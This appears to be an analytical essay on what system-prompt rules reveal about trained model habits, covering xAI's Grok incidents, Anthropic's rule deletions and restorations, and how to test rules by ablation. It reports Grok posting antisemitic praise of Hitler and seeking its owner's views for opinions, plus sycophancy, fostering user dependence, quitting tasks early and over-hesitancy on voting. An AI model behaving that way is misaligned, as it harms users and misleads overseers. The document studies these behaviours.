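Twice in 2025, xAI blamed its own instructions for behaviour that observers could easily have blamed on Grok's training. In May, Grok answered innocuous questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its usual review.

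According to SpaceDaily, Grok's reply to one user included the claim that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This conflicts with xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised, but there was an instruction.

The July incident was harder for outsiders to diagnose. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that by the next day Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so observers had some reason to suspect new training.

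Early explanations of Grok's offensive posts mentioned both training and instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall was unsurprised, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. He also thought recent changes to Grok had encouraged the posts. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) wrote that Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, had likely played a role.

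xAI then investigated with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes. It found that the update had brought back outdated instructions, and it blamed three lines in particular:

- Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

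According to xAI, these lines led Grok to give unethical or controversial opinions to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours.

None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jewish people. If xAI had kept them and added a ban on praising Hitler, most readers of the new prompt would have inferred that Grok's extremist output came from training, because the three lines responsible would have looked like advice on tone.

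Some outsiders correctly suspected Grok's system prompt but didn't have the relevant text. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had just told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid well-supported claims because they are "politically incorrect". According to NPR, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, but it wasn't one of the three lines that xAI later blamed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that xAI's published prompts had never included the line about telling it like it is. As with GPT-4o in April, outsiders compared the available versions and found a suspicious deletion that probably wasn't the main cause.

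xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, and The Decoder notes that it faulted the prompt and not the underlying language model. But ablation is the right kind of evidence for such a claim. If the posts stop when the lines are gone, they depended on the lines. Another model might have responded differently to the same instructions, so the result doesn't rule out a contribution from Grok's training.

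Days later, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder reports that nothing in the official prompt told it to consider Musk's views. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and so tried to align itself with the company. xAI then responded to this real tendency in the model by adding a rule that told it to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

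### Two rules that may point back to training

nilenso calls its explanations thought exercises and not proven conjectures. Its case for a training cause looks strongest for two rules, OpenAI's ban on misspelling apply_patch and Cursor's statement that its model Composer isn't GPT or Claude.

OpenAI has confirmed that models misuse the apply_patch tool. OpenAI's *feat* (2025), a record of changes to the Codex code, notes in June 2025 that GPT-4.1 didn't always call the tool correctly and that the error was predictable. A separate change from August, also titled *feat*, describes "applypatch" as an occasional misspelling and makes the software accept it. Neither record confirms nilenso's explanation that OpenAI used older names for the tool during reinforcement learning.

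Outside OpenAI's own products, some models show a related habit of trying to run apply_patch as a terminal command where no such command exists. jeffnash's *Patch-22* offers a small program for people who have this problem. Codex used to handle apply_patch as if it were a terminal command, so OpenAI's models may well have learned the habit in training.

Cursor has a rule against the same mistake, but there the conversation history could also cause it. Cursor's users can switch models partway through a chat, and the new model then sees which tools the previous one used. Heule and Katz say that Cursor adds instructions to stop the new model from calling tools it doesn't have.

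One of the misspellings in the Codex rule also has a possible source outside training. In OpenAI's August code, if a model runs apply_patch without a patch, the program prints a help message that spells the name correctly once and then as "apply-patch". A model that reads this message could copy the mistake. That wouldn't explain "applypatch", or a misspelling in a conversation where the message never appeared.

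nilenso's explanation would be in serious trouble if other companies' models, given the same tool and instructions, misspelled the name as often as OpenAI's do. The mistake would then be an ordinary slip that needs no special history. OpenAI could refute the explanation directly if its records showed that it had never used either spelling in training.

In its rule about Composer, Cursor says the model is not GPT, Grok, Gemini, Claude or any other publicly known language model. nilenso thinks Composer may sometimes call itself ChatGPT, as open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek do, because that name is so common in their training data. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reports that Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi 2.5, an open model from China. This makes nilenso's explanation more plausible for those versions, but its example may come from an earlier version.

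Two other reasons for the rule are plausible. If a user switches from GPT to Composer during a conversation, Composer may see earlier messages in which the assistant called itself GPT. Cursor also offers Composer alongside competitors' models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the names separate even if Composer rarely confuses them.

nilenso's explanation would be wrong if Composer never claimed to be another assistant when asked in a new conversation, with no system prompt or other text naming a model. Cursor could run that test easily. Outsiders could put the same question to Kimi 2.5, but the answer would be weaker evidence, because Cursor's later training may have changed what the model calls itself.

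## What does it mean when a rule is removed or comes back?

When a developer deletes a rule, readers tend to assume that training has fixed the habit behind it. Breunig turned this assumption into a general hypothesis in 2025. He called short instructions aimed at well-known faults "hotfixes," the programmers' term for quick repairs to a running product. In his account, a developer who notices a fault too late to retrain the model adds a line to the system prompt, then corrects the fault in the next model's post-training and deletes the line. The next model has faults of its own, so the developer writes new lines for those.

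Anthropic's old rule against "certainly" followed this cycle, according to Askell, who wrote it. If most hotfixes do the same, we would expect developers to delete them when they release a new model and keep them in the prompts of older models, whose training hasn't changed. We would also expect the new model to be free of the fault even when used through the API with no system prompt, and the rule to stay deleted unless later training brings the fault back.

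### From Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

Breunig thought the Claude 4 prompt confirmed the hypothesis. Anthropic had removed all the hotfixes he had found in the Claude 3.7 prompt, including one against hackneyed imagery in poems. When he asked Claude 4 how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question many earlier models had answered wrong, it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with the old faults through reinforcement learning.

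Willison quoted two of the deleted rules. One required Claude 3.7 to number each word or letter before giving a count. The other required it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant.

Willison then tested Claude Sonnet 4 for both faults, on claude.ai and through the API. The model counted the Rs correctly in both. For the puzzle, he used Riley Goodside's altered version of an old riddle, in which a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy! He's my son!" In the usual version, the surgeon turns out to be the boy's mother. Goodside's version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, so there is no puzzle to solve. Both times, Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers. When Willison put the deleted puzzle rule back into the system prompt, the model still needed a lot of prodding to answer correctly.

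The counting result fits Breunig's hypothesis, but the riddle result doesn't, because Anthropic deleted the puzzle rule while the new model still had the fault on this riddle. Perhaps the rule no longer helped enough to be worth keeping, as Willison's last test suggests. Training may have fixed the fault for most altered puzzles but not this one, or Anthropic may have decided that users didn't want to see every premise repeated.

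Even the strawberry result is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 2025 the question was so famous that a model could have learned the answer without getting better at counting letters. Less familiar words would have been a better test.

We can treat the deletion of a rule as evidence about a model's habits, just as we treat the rule itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 50% chance of having lost a fault. If the fault is gone, the developer deletes the rule against it 80% of the time. If the fault remains, the developer still deletes the rule 30% of the time, because it didn't work or no longer suited the product. A deletion then raises the chance that the fault is gone from 50% to about 73%.

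Claude 4's rule against flattery is another test of Breunig's hypothesis. He identified the rule as a new hotfix, so under his hypothesis it should eventually have disappeared. It was gone by April 2026 at the latest, since none of the three prompt versions in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains it. This fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, although that finding was about unjustified agreement, not opening compliments.

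The limit of one question per reply has lasted much longer. Willison read it in May 2025 as a hint that Claude had been too pushy, and it was still in the Opus 5 prompt in November 2026. Either several rounds of training failed to remove the habit or, more likely, Anthropic prefers Claude to ask one question at a time.

A developer may also keep a rule after training has reduced the fault it targets, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 with the rule against suggesting substitutes that imitate self-harm. Keeping an unnecessary safety rule does little harm compared with removing one that the model still needs, so developers are more likely to remove a style rule than a safety rule once training has fixed the fault.

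### The rule against "genuinely"

In the Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026, Anthropic told Claude to avoid saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Willison noticed in April that the Opus 4.7 prompt lacked this line and presumed the new model no longer had this habit.

Six weeks later, Anthropic brought the rule back in Opus 4.8, but the company's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) bans "actually" instead of "straightforward". Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated twelve days after that, has no such rule. For Opus 5, Anthropic restored the original three words and this time explained that they come off as disingenuous (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

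| Date of prompt in 2026 | Model | Words Claude should avoid | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | No |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | No rule | |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | genuinely, honestly, actually | No |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | No rule | |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
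| 30 October and 9 November | Opus 5 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
| 30 October and 9 November | Opus 4.7 | No rule | |

In April Anthropic also deleted a rule against emotes and actions inside asterisks, and Willison gave the same explanation for both deletions. The emote rule has not returned in any later prompt in the table, as the hotfix hypothesis predicts. Someone reading the April prompt diff could not tell which of the two rules would come back.

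A prompt diff can make an old rule look new, depending on which two prompts a reader compares, as with the paragraph on drugs in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Willison keeps a file for each family of Claude models, so the Fable 5.1 prompt is compared with the Fable 5 prompt. The rule against "genuinely" therefore looks new in September, but Anthropic had used the same wording for Opus 5 in July. Two other passages that Willison noted as changes in Fable 5.1, on being concise and on not apologising to rude users, were already in the Opus 4.8 prompt in May.

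Anthropic had already banned the word "honestly" in February, so the company is unlikely to have noticed the overuse too late to train it out of Fable 5.1, as Breunig suggested it might have.

Training may have weakened the habit in Opus 4.7 and strengthened it again in Opus 4.8, since small differences in the reward signal can have large effects. There is some evidence that Opus 4.7 was different. By 30 October Anthropic had rewritten its prompt, and much of the section on tone now matches the Opus 4.8 prompt word for word. The rewritten prompt still left out the line about "genuinely", though the prompts for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all had some version of it by then. But Anthropic may have seen no reason to change the style of Opus 4.7, which by October was an old model kept mainly for people who preferred it.

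We can infer much less about the model from the missing rule on "genuinely" in the Fable 5 prompt. Anthropic dropped several of the Opus 4.8 prompt's style rules at once, including those on conciseness, emojis and pet names. For Fable 5.1 it restored the rules on conciseness and "genuinely", but not those on emojis and pet names. If Anthropic restored those two because Fable 5 had turned out to need them, then Fable 5 had the habit of using "genuinely" all along, and the rule was missing for some reason other than the habit being gone.

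The third possibility is a change of policy. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is how the words sound, which would apply to every model, but Opus 4.7 never got the rule back. Anthropic also doesn't seem to dislike the word "genuinely" itself. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, which bans the word, Anthropic tells Claude to acknowledge people's bad experiences with crisis services "proportionately and genuinely". Anthropic is more likely objecting to overuse, which Willison describes as a common complaint about Claude's style.

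Recent Claude models probably share this habit to different degrees, and it was probably weaker in Opus 4.7. Willison's reading of the April deletion may therefore have been right about that model, but concluding that Anthropic had permanently solved the problem would have been a mistake.

The number of prompts with the rule is weaker evidence of a trained habit than it seems, because some prompts may repeat earlier ones. Anthropic's switch to "actually" for Opus 4.8 suggests that somebody had looked at that model's answers. The Opus 5 prompt went back to the three words from February, in the same order, so the old line may have been copied. The Fable 5.1 prompt then used the Opus 5 wording unchanged, so those two prompts are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

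Breunig recommended watching whether the rule survives into the next generation, which now means Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If Anthropic drops the rule for those models but keeps it for Opus 5, that would be some evidence for the hotfix hypothesis, though the April deletion is a reason not to treat the removal as final.

### When the prompt changes but the model doesn't

When a rule differs between two models' prompts, the difference may reflect new training, a change of mind at the company, or both. New training can't explain a rule that appears or disappears between revisions of a single model's prompt, since the model is nominally the same before and after. Willison keeps separate files for these revisions and notes, for example, that Anthropic revised the Opus 4 prompt twice.

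Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and, according to its page for the model, published revised prompts on 30 October and 9 November. The October revision added rules and removed none of the existing ones on conduct. The additions include the ban on mannered phrases, a rule against quoting users' own messages back to them, a section on medicine for children, and a long passage on politicians and voting.

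If Opus 5 overused em dashes or phrases like "honest caveat" in October, it presumably did so in July too. Anthropic may have learned of the problem from users, or it may have tolerated it for fourteen weeks before acting. Either way, a reader who concluded from the launch prompt that Opus 5 had no such habit would probably have been wrong.

Anthropic also published revised prompts for Opus 4.7 on the same two dates. It added the section on children's medicine to both models' prompts in identical words, so this was probably a product decision or a precaution against a risk common to both models. It put the ban on mannered phrases only in Opus 5's prompt. That supports the view that the ban responds to how Opus 5 writes, although Anthropic may also have been willing to put more effort into the newer model.

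The same doubt applies to the passage on politicians, which Anthropic added only for Opus 5. Anthropic published it four days before the US midterm elections of 3 November, so the election is an obvious motive. But an election policy should have covered Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic thought too few people used that model.

Ten days later, Anthropic revised the advice on voting. In October it had told Opus 5 not to answer a voting question by pointing to the candidate or party associated with a user's personal characteristics. In November it told Opus 5 not to answer from such a characteristic alone, and added a paragraph asking it to help people decide as fully as it can. Anthropic also told the model not to open with what it won't do, and not to lecture when it declines to fill out a ballot.

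Anthropic wrote these lines only ten days after adding restrictions on the same subject. The October rules may have made Claude too hesitant about voting, so the lines aren't clear evidence of a trained habit of lecturing. Anthropic could test whether the rules caused the hesitancy by giving Opus 5 the same voting questions with the July and October prompts.

Anthropic also restored two rules to the Opus 5 prompt without changing the model. In the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic told Claude to avoid reflective listening (repeating people's feelings back to them) when this would amplify negative emotions, and not to ask safety assessment questions of someone who might be in a crisis. Both rules were missing when Opus 5 launched and returned in October.

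Training can't have brought the behaviour back in the meantime. Anthropic may have left the rules out by mistake, or removed them because it thought Opus 5 didn't need them and later found that it did. It may also have restored them just as a precaution. None of these explanations requires a habit to have gone away and returned, so the return of a rule in a new model's prompt doesn't show that one did.

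Developers can also delete a rule without retraining the model. In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to see a task through to a complete answer instead of stopping partway. By 30 October, it had removed the whole section containing that instruction and added a shorter passage on finding tools. Opus 4.7 was still the same model, so training hadn't stopped it from quitting early. Anthropic probably reused text it had written for Opus 4.8, whose prompt has the same passage on tools.

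Dated prompts can also rule out a suspected cause. Breunig partly blamed the dense writing of Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a prompt that discouraged bullets. That may be true of Fable 5, but Anthropic's published launch prompt for Opus 5 already allowed lists wherever they helped with clarity. If Opus 5 wrote densely from the start, either something else was responsible or Anthropic discouraged bullets in text it didn't publish. The possibility of unpublished instructions limits every comparison of published prompts.

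### Other reasons to delete a rule

Sometimes a rule becomes unnecessary because a new model has more recent training data. Anthropic told Claude 4 in May 2025 that Donald Trump was the current president, and the Opus 4.6 prompt still included such a line nine months later. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, a change Willison attributes to that model's newer knowledge cutoff, January 2026. As the hotfix hypothesis predicts, training removed the fault and the developer then removed the rule, but the fault was outdated knowledge rather than a habit.

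Anthropic dropped its rules against encouraging dependence from the Fable 5.1 prompt without explanation. In the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it had told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, and never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or express a desire for them to continue. Breunig speculated that the rules had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, in the best case, or had led people to use Claude less, in the worst.

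No public evidence supports either explanation. The hotfix hypothesis suggests a third, that Anthropic had trained the newer models not to cling to users. The passage was already missing from the Opus 5 prompt in July, so Anthropic had decided to drop it for at least one model well before Breunig noticed in September. The rules weren't in the Opus 4.7 prompt in April, appeared in May, and were gone from the next Opus prompt two months later, which leaves little time for a problem to arise and for Anthropic to train it away.

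The deletion was also only partial. Anthropic no longer forbids Claude to invite further conversation in general, but it still tells Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to respect a user's wish to end the conversation, and not to ask the person to stay or try to get another reply. It had told Opus 4.7 much the same in April, before it wrote the longer passage.

The largest known deletion was in Claude Code, where Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic cut the system prompt for the newest models by 80% (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). In that interview, Shihipar said that they had been "over-constraining Claude", and that models from around the time of Opus 4 needed a lot of examples, but the newer ones came up with better ideas than the examples they were given. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar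 says that prompts began short, grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

Shihipar also said the team removes prohibitions because Claude reacts very strongly to being told not to do something, and gets confused if a user later asks for it. The team therefore writes fewer hard constraints and more background. This may also be why Anthropic added a reason to the rule against "genuinely" when it restored the rule for Opus 5. If so, the rule is longer because of how newer models handle instructions, and its length doesn't show that the habit got worse.

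Wu explained that some of the old instructions were right only about 90% of the time. For example, the prompt had told Claude always to verify changes to the part of a program that users see. This wasted effort when someone only wanted to replace a few words of text, so the team limited the instruction to larger changes. Wu wasn't satisfied with the new version either, because a large change is hard to define. Anthropic changed the rule because it wanted less checking in some cases and trusted the newer models to judge when, not because it had trained Claude to verify more reliably without a reminder.

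When a developer throws out most of a prompt, it deletes many rules whether or not the faults behind them are gone. In the invented example, the developer deleted a rule 80% of the time if the fault was gone and 30% if it remained. If a large cut raised those chances to 90% and 70%, the deletion of any one rule would increase the probability that its fault is gone from 50% to only 56%.

One part of the hotfix hypothesis holds here. Wu said that older models still get the full prompt, which is what we would expect if newer models no longer need some of its rules. But we can't tell from the prompt alone whether a rule was removed because newer models no longer have the fault it was meant to correct, or because they follow the rule so literally that it does more harm than the fault.

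In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to make one call to tools such as search for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks, and five to ten for deeper research. In the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt, it replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as Claude needs to answer well. Breunig suggested that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally, or that Anthropic had done a lot of post-training on this task.

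But Anthropic doesn't shorten every rule for its newer models. In the same revision, it greatly expanded its definition of sensitive financial details to include salaries and savings balances but not rent payments or budgets. Breunig thinks requests involving these details had caused enough problems to justify a rewrite. A model that can decide well how often to search may still need to be told where a company has drawn an arbitrary line.

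## How can a habit suspected from a rule be tested?

The most direct way to test a suspected habit is to remove the rule from the system prompt and count how often the habit appears. xAI ran such ablations on Grok's prompt in July 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar ones on Claude Code's prompt. Outsiders can do the same if they have the prompt's text and API access to the model.

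### Three versions of the prompt

A test should start with one rule and a claim about it, such as "without this line, the model would say 'genuinely' more often". The tester should define the behaviour before reading any replies. This is easy for a single word, but many rules cover things that are only sometimes a fault. OpenAI's goblin rule, which Willison (2026) quotes, also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and makes an exception for creatures relevant to the request. A tester would have to count mentions of all these creatures and decide which were relevant, preferably without knowing which prompt produced each reply.

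In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They argue that raw frequency isn't enough to identify one, since technical terms often need repeating and reassurance suits some conversations. They recommend comparing the model's output with a baseline of writing that has a similar purpose and audience. A tester can show that a rule makes a phrase rarer by deleting the rule, but needs such a baseline to show that the model overuses the phrase.

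The test requests should be ordinary ones, like those where people noticed the behaviour, and they shouldn't mention it. Complaints are a good guide to which requests to use. Cat Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team turns users' complaints into tests, such as complaints that Claude Code says it's time to go to sleep, or that it finishes two parts of a five-part task and asks whether to continue.

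The model then answers the same requests with the full system prompt, with only that line removed, and with no system prompt. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Full prompt | Prompt without the line | No prompt | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | Common | Training caused a habit, and the rule suppresses it |
| Common | Common | Common | Training caused a habit, and the rule fails to suppress it |
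| Rare | Common | Rare | Another instruction causes the behaviour, and the rule corrects it |
| Common | Common | Rare | Another instruction causes the behaviour, and the rule fails to correct it |
| Rare | Rare | Common | Training caused a habit, but other instructions suppress it without the rule's help |
| Rare | Rare | Rare | The model has no such habit, or these requests don't bring it out |
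| Common | Rare | Rare | The rule itself causes the behaviour |
| Common | Rare | Common | Other instructions suppress a trained habit, and the rule revives it |

If a tester only deletes the rule, they can't tell whether the behaviour is a trained habit or a side effect of another instruction, because it appears in both cases. Comparing only the full prompt with no prompt is no better. If another instruction causes the behaviour and the rule corrects it, the behaviour is rare in both conditions, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the rule does nothing.

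A behaviour that is rare without a system prompt may still come partly from training. For an agent such as Codex, removing the whole prompt also removes the description of its job, so the model may treat a programming task as an ordinary chat. Some trained habits also depend on the setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward signal for a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asks for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. Giving the same prompt to another company's model would help to show whether training is involved, since a behaviour that came from the prompt alone should appear there too.

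Testers should also run all the conditions at about the same time and record the date and the exact model version. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can change the model behind an API name without changing the name. Xiaomi did this on 25 September 2026, when it replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version meant to repeat itself less. Anyone who had counted repeated phrases with the rule on 24 September and without it on 26 September would have been comparing two different models.

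Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude's apps, so a tester can send one through the API with and without a particular line and compare the responses. The result applies to the published prompt but may not apply to the longer one the app uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a model uses a suspect phrase in 60 of 400 replies without the rule and in 20 of 400 replies with it. (These numbers are invented.) The rates are 15% and 5%, so the difference is 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance from one test to the next, is

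√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 6 to 14 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the rule probably does suppress the phrase.

The third condition, with no system prompt, tests whether training caused the habit. If the model uses the phrase in 56 of 400 replies (14%), the rate is almost the same as with the rule deleted. The interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 6 points, so the other instructions seem to matter little, and the habit is probably trained. But if the model uses the phrase in only 8 of 400 replies (2%), something else in the prompt causes most of the uses that the rule was suppressing.

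This calculation assumes 400 different requests. Testers often save effort by asking 40 questions ten times each, but ten replies to the same question tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.3 and each condition has its own 40 questions, the interval widens from 6–14 points to about 2–18. Using the same questions in every condition recovers some of the lost precision. In the experiment with forbidden words, Rana sampled 16 answers to each question. Because answers to the same question tend to be similar, Rana calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

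Rarer habits take more replies to detect. If a model does something in 1% of its replies, a tester who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no example. Reading about 300 replies lowers that chance to 5%.

Testing many rules or phrases at once makes a false positive more likely. A tester who checks 20 phrases that a rule doesn't affect has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 95% level. This is the main reason to choose the rule and the phrase before testing.

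### Running Codex without the goblin rule

OpenAI has made one such test unusually easy. With its account of the goblins, it published a command that starts Codex without the rule. The command copies the instructions for GPT-5.5 from a file on the user's computer to a temporary file, leaving out every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the edited copy. OpenAI offered the command to anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free", but testers can also use it to run the developer's own prompt with one rule missing, which is usually the hardest version to get.

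A tester could give Codex the same few hundred everyday tasks, such as explaining an error or reviewing a change, with and without the rule, and count the irrelevant mentions of creatures in its messages. Comparing the two sets of instructions first would be sensible, because the command deletes whole lines and would also remove any other instruction on the same line as the rule. The result would apply to GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

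Nobody seems to have published a count made with this command. The closest attempt is a forum post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written the day after the rule attracted attention on Twitter. It tested five GPT models through the API, ten times per question, with no system prompt and with the full Codex prompt. It did not test the Codex prompt with only the goblin line removed.

GPT-5.5 hardly mentioned goblins. When the author asked for a creature beginning with G, it answered "giraffe" all ten times in both conditions. It never chose "goblin" as its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", although GPT-5.2 did so eight times out of ten without a prompt. It also mentioned no goblins in either condition when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. The author concluded that the results counted against training from human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards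 thinking that coding personas sometimes lead the model to mention goblins.

OpenAI then reported that training was the cause. The test probably missed the habit because its questions didn't resemble the situations in which people had noticed it. OpenAI's employees had seen GPT-5.5 use goblins as metaphors in Codex. A request for a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and asking directly for a creature doesn't test whether the model brings one up unprompted. The fantasy question did leave room, but a model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its replies to that question would still mention none in ten replies about 6% of the time. If it mentioned them in one reply in a hundred, ten replies would miss the habit about 90% of the time.

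The same post contains better evidence. It quotes Arena, a service that collects data on how people use many models, as confirming the trend in its own traffic, where the models had no instruction against goblins. This was close to the condition without a system prompt, but with real requests and many more of them.

The post also shows why the missing condition matters. Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without a prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. The difference is too large to be chance, but we can't tell whether the ban on goblins or another part of the long prompt caused it. Asking the question again with OpenAI's command would show which.

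### Why failure is a poor measure of strength

How often a model breaks a rule doesn't reliably show how strong the habit is without the rule, though readers who can't run a test sometimes judge by it. In Freeburg's counts, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 used em dashes about equally often without instructions, but only DeepSeek V3 still used some under a ban.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how much failures can depend on an instruction's wording alone. They told coding agents to add the comment "# @tracked" to every Python function they wrote or changed. They put the instruction at the end of a project's instruction file, which agents load alongside the system prompt, and worded it in four ways. The agents attempted 86 tasks three times with each wording. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function had the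 comment.

| Model | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

No model would write this invented comment unless asked, so the default behaviour was the same throughout. Yet Sonnet 5 failed in 28% of sessions with one wording and 83% with another. If failure rates measured habit, the same model would seem to have a weak habit of leaving out the comment with the first wording and a very strong one with the second.

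Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style and one rather artificial rule, so the results may reflect those sentences more than prohibitions in general. Their "never" version also requires an action, whereas a rule against flattery requires the model to refrain from one. But the experiment does show that a failure rate doesn't depend on the habit alone, and that adding a reason can help one model and hurt another.

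The other rules in a prompt can matter as well. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), researchers gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and asked for a short essay. By 80 rules, none of the models produced a reply that obeyed every rule. Even a model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would obey them all in only about 1.7% of its replies. A model given a long prompt is therefore almost certain to break a rule, and users are likely to remember which one.

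Studies disagree about whether a rule's position matters. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most of the models it tested followed rules at the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. Nearly all did worse with more than 15 rules. But Tsuchida and colleagues report that earlier research on coding agents' instruction files found no effect of position, file length or conflicting rules. Perhaps the effect depends on the task, or is too small to notice when an agent spends most of its time reading and writing code.

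When the model and the wording of the ban stay the same, a failure is some evidence of a strong habit. Rana's small Qwen model broke the ban much more often on questions where it had been very likely to use the forbidden word, but the strength of the habit only loosely predicted failure. Without the ban, the model had at least an 80% chance of giving the word on 903 of the questions. Under the ban, its default answer avoided the word on 465 of these and contained it on 438, though the tendency was about equally strong in both groups.

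### Capitals and repetition

As Askell's "never, ever" showed, a developer may use forceful wording only to reduce the last few slips. The force needed also depends on the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares instructions with verbs of different strength, from "must" through "should" to "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time, whatever the verb. Grok and DeepSeek complied far less often when the verb was weaker than a command. So a developer who writes "MUST" for Grok and "should" for Llama may be dealing with the same habit.

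Emphasis in a rule can also reflect how an older model behaved, if nobody has edited the rule since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to avoid unnecessary absolute rules and notes that older prompts often rely on words such as ALWAYS and NEVER. Anthropic has given similar advice about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026). These models respond more to the system prompt than earlier ones did, so capitals that once got a model to use a tool may now make it use the tool too often.

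Developers may repeat a rule because models follow instructions less reliably while doing another task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts that combined a formatting rule with another task. The extra task reduced compliance with the formatting rule by 2% to 21%, with the largest drops for rules about how to end a reply. A reminder that extracted the rule, emphasised it and repeated it at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%. The study didn't test those three changes separately, so the improvement may not have come from repetition. Still, the results give developers a reason to write a rule twice even when the model has no particular tendency to break it.

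### Can a ban bring the forbidden thing to mind?

Rana found that a ban can occasionally make a model more likely to use the forbidden word. Similarly, in a well-known psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to think of anything else. Several researchers have looked for the same effect in language models.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 5,000 short prompts. Each prompt named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) of other text. The researchers measured how probable the forbidden word was at the end of the prompt. It was most probable soon after the ban, and its probability stayed high for longer if the intervening text was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the other models, showed little or no rise in the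 word's probability after the ban.

Mann and colleagues' main baseline was the same ban followed by a very long stretch of text. A word that has just appeared tends to be more probable than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, so part of the rebound may come from the mention rather than the prohibition. This distinction hardly matters to someone writing a system prompt, since a ban on a word has to mention it. A bigger limitation is that they measured probabilities rather than replies. Several of the models were also small and old, and some had never been trained to follow instructions.

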